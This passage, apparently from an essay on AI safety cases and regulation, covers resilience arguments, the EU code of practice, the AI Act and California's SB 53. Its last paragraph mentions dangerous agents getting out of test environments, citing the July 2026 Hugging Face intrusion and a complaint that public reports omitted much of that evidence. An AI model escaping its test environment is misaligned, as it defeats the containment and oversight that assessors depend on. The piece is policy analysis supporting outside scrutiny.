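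Bloomfield and Rushby would again put simpler systems around the model, but for more general AI they rely increasingly on *resilience*, the ability to recover after a failure. They admit that resilience does not work when a single failure would be irreversible. For such cases, they suggest using the same techniques to detect near misses early, much as the shuttles' operator counts overlooked people.

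Regulators have begun to ask for documents that resemble safety cases. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must justify accepting the risks of their most capable models and describe the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. They must normally also use independent evaluators. The European Commission's powers to enforce the AI Act's rules for such models took effect in August 2026. California's SB 53 makes large developers publish how they use outside assessors but does not require an audit.

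The intrusion into Hugging Face in July 2026 shows why outside assessors need access to the developer's internal incident records, as well as the right to publish their conclusions when the developer disagrees. A safety case for testing dangerous agents depends on the claim that they stay inside the test environment, and the obvious indicator is how often they get out. By the figures in California's complaint, an assessor who relied on OpenAI's public reports would have missed about two thirds of the evidence against that claim.
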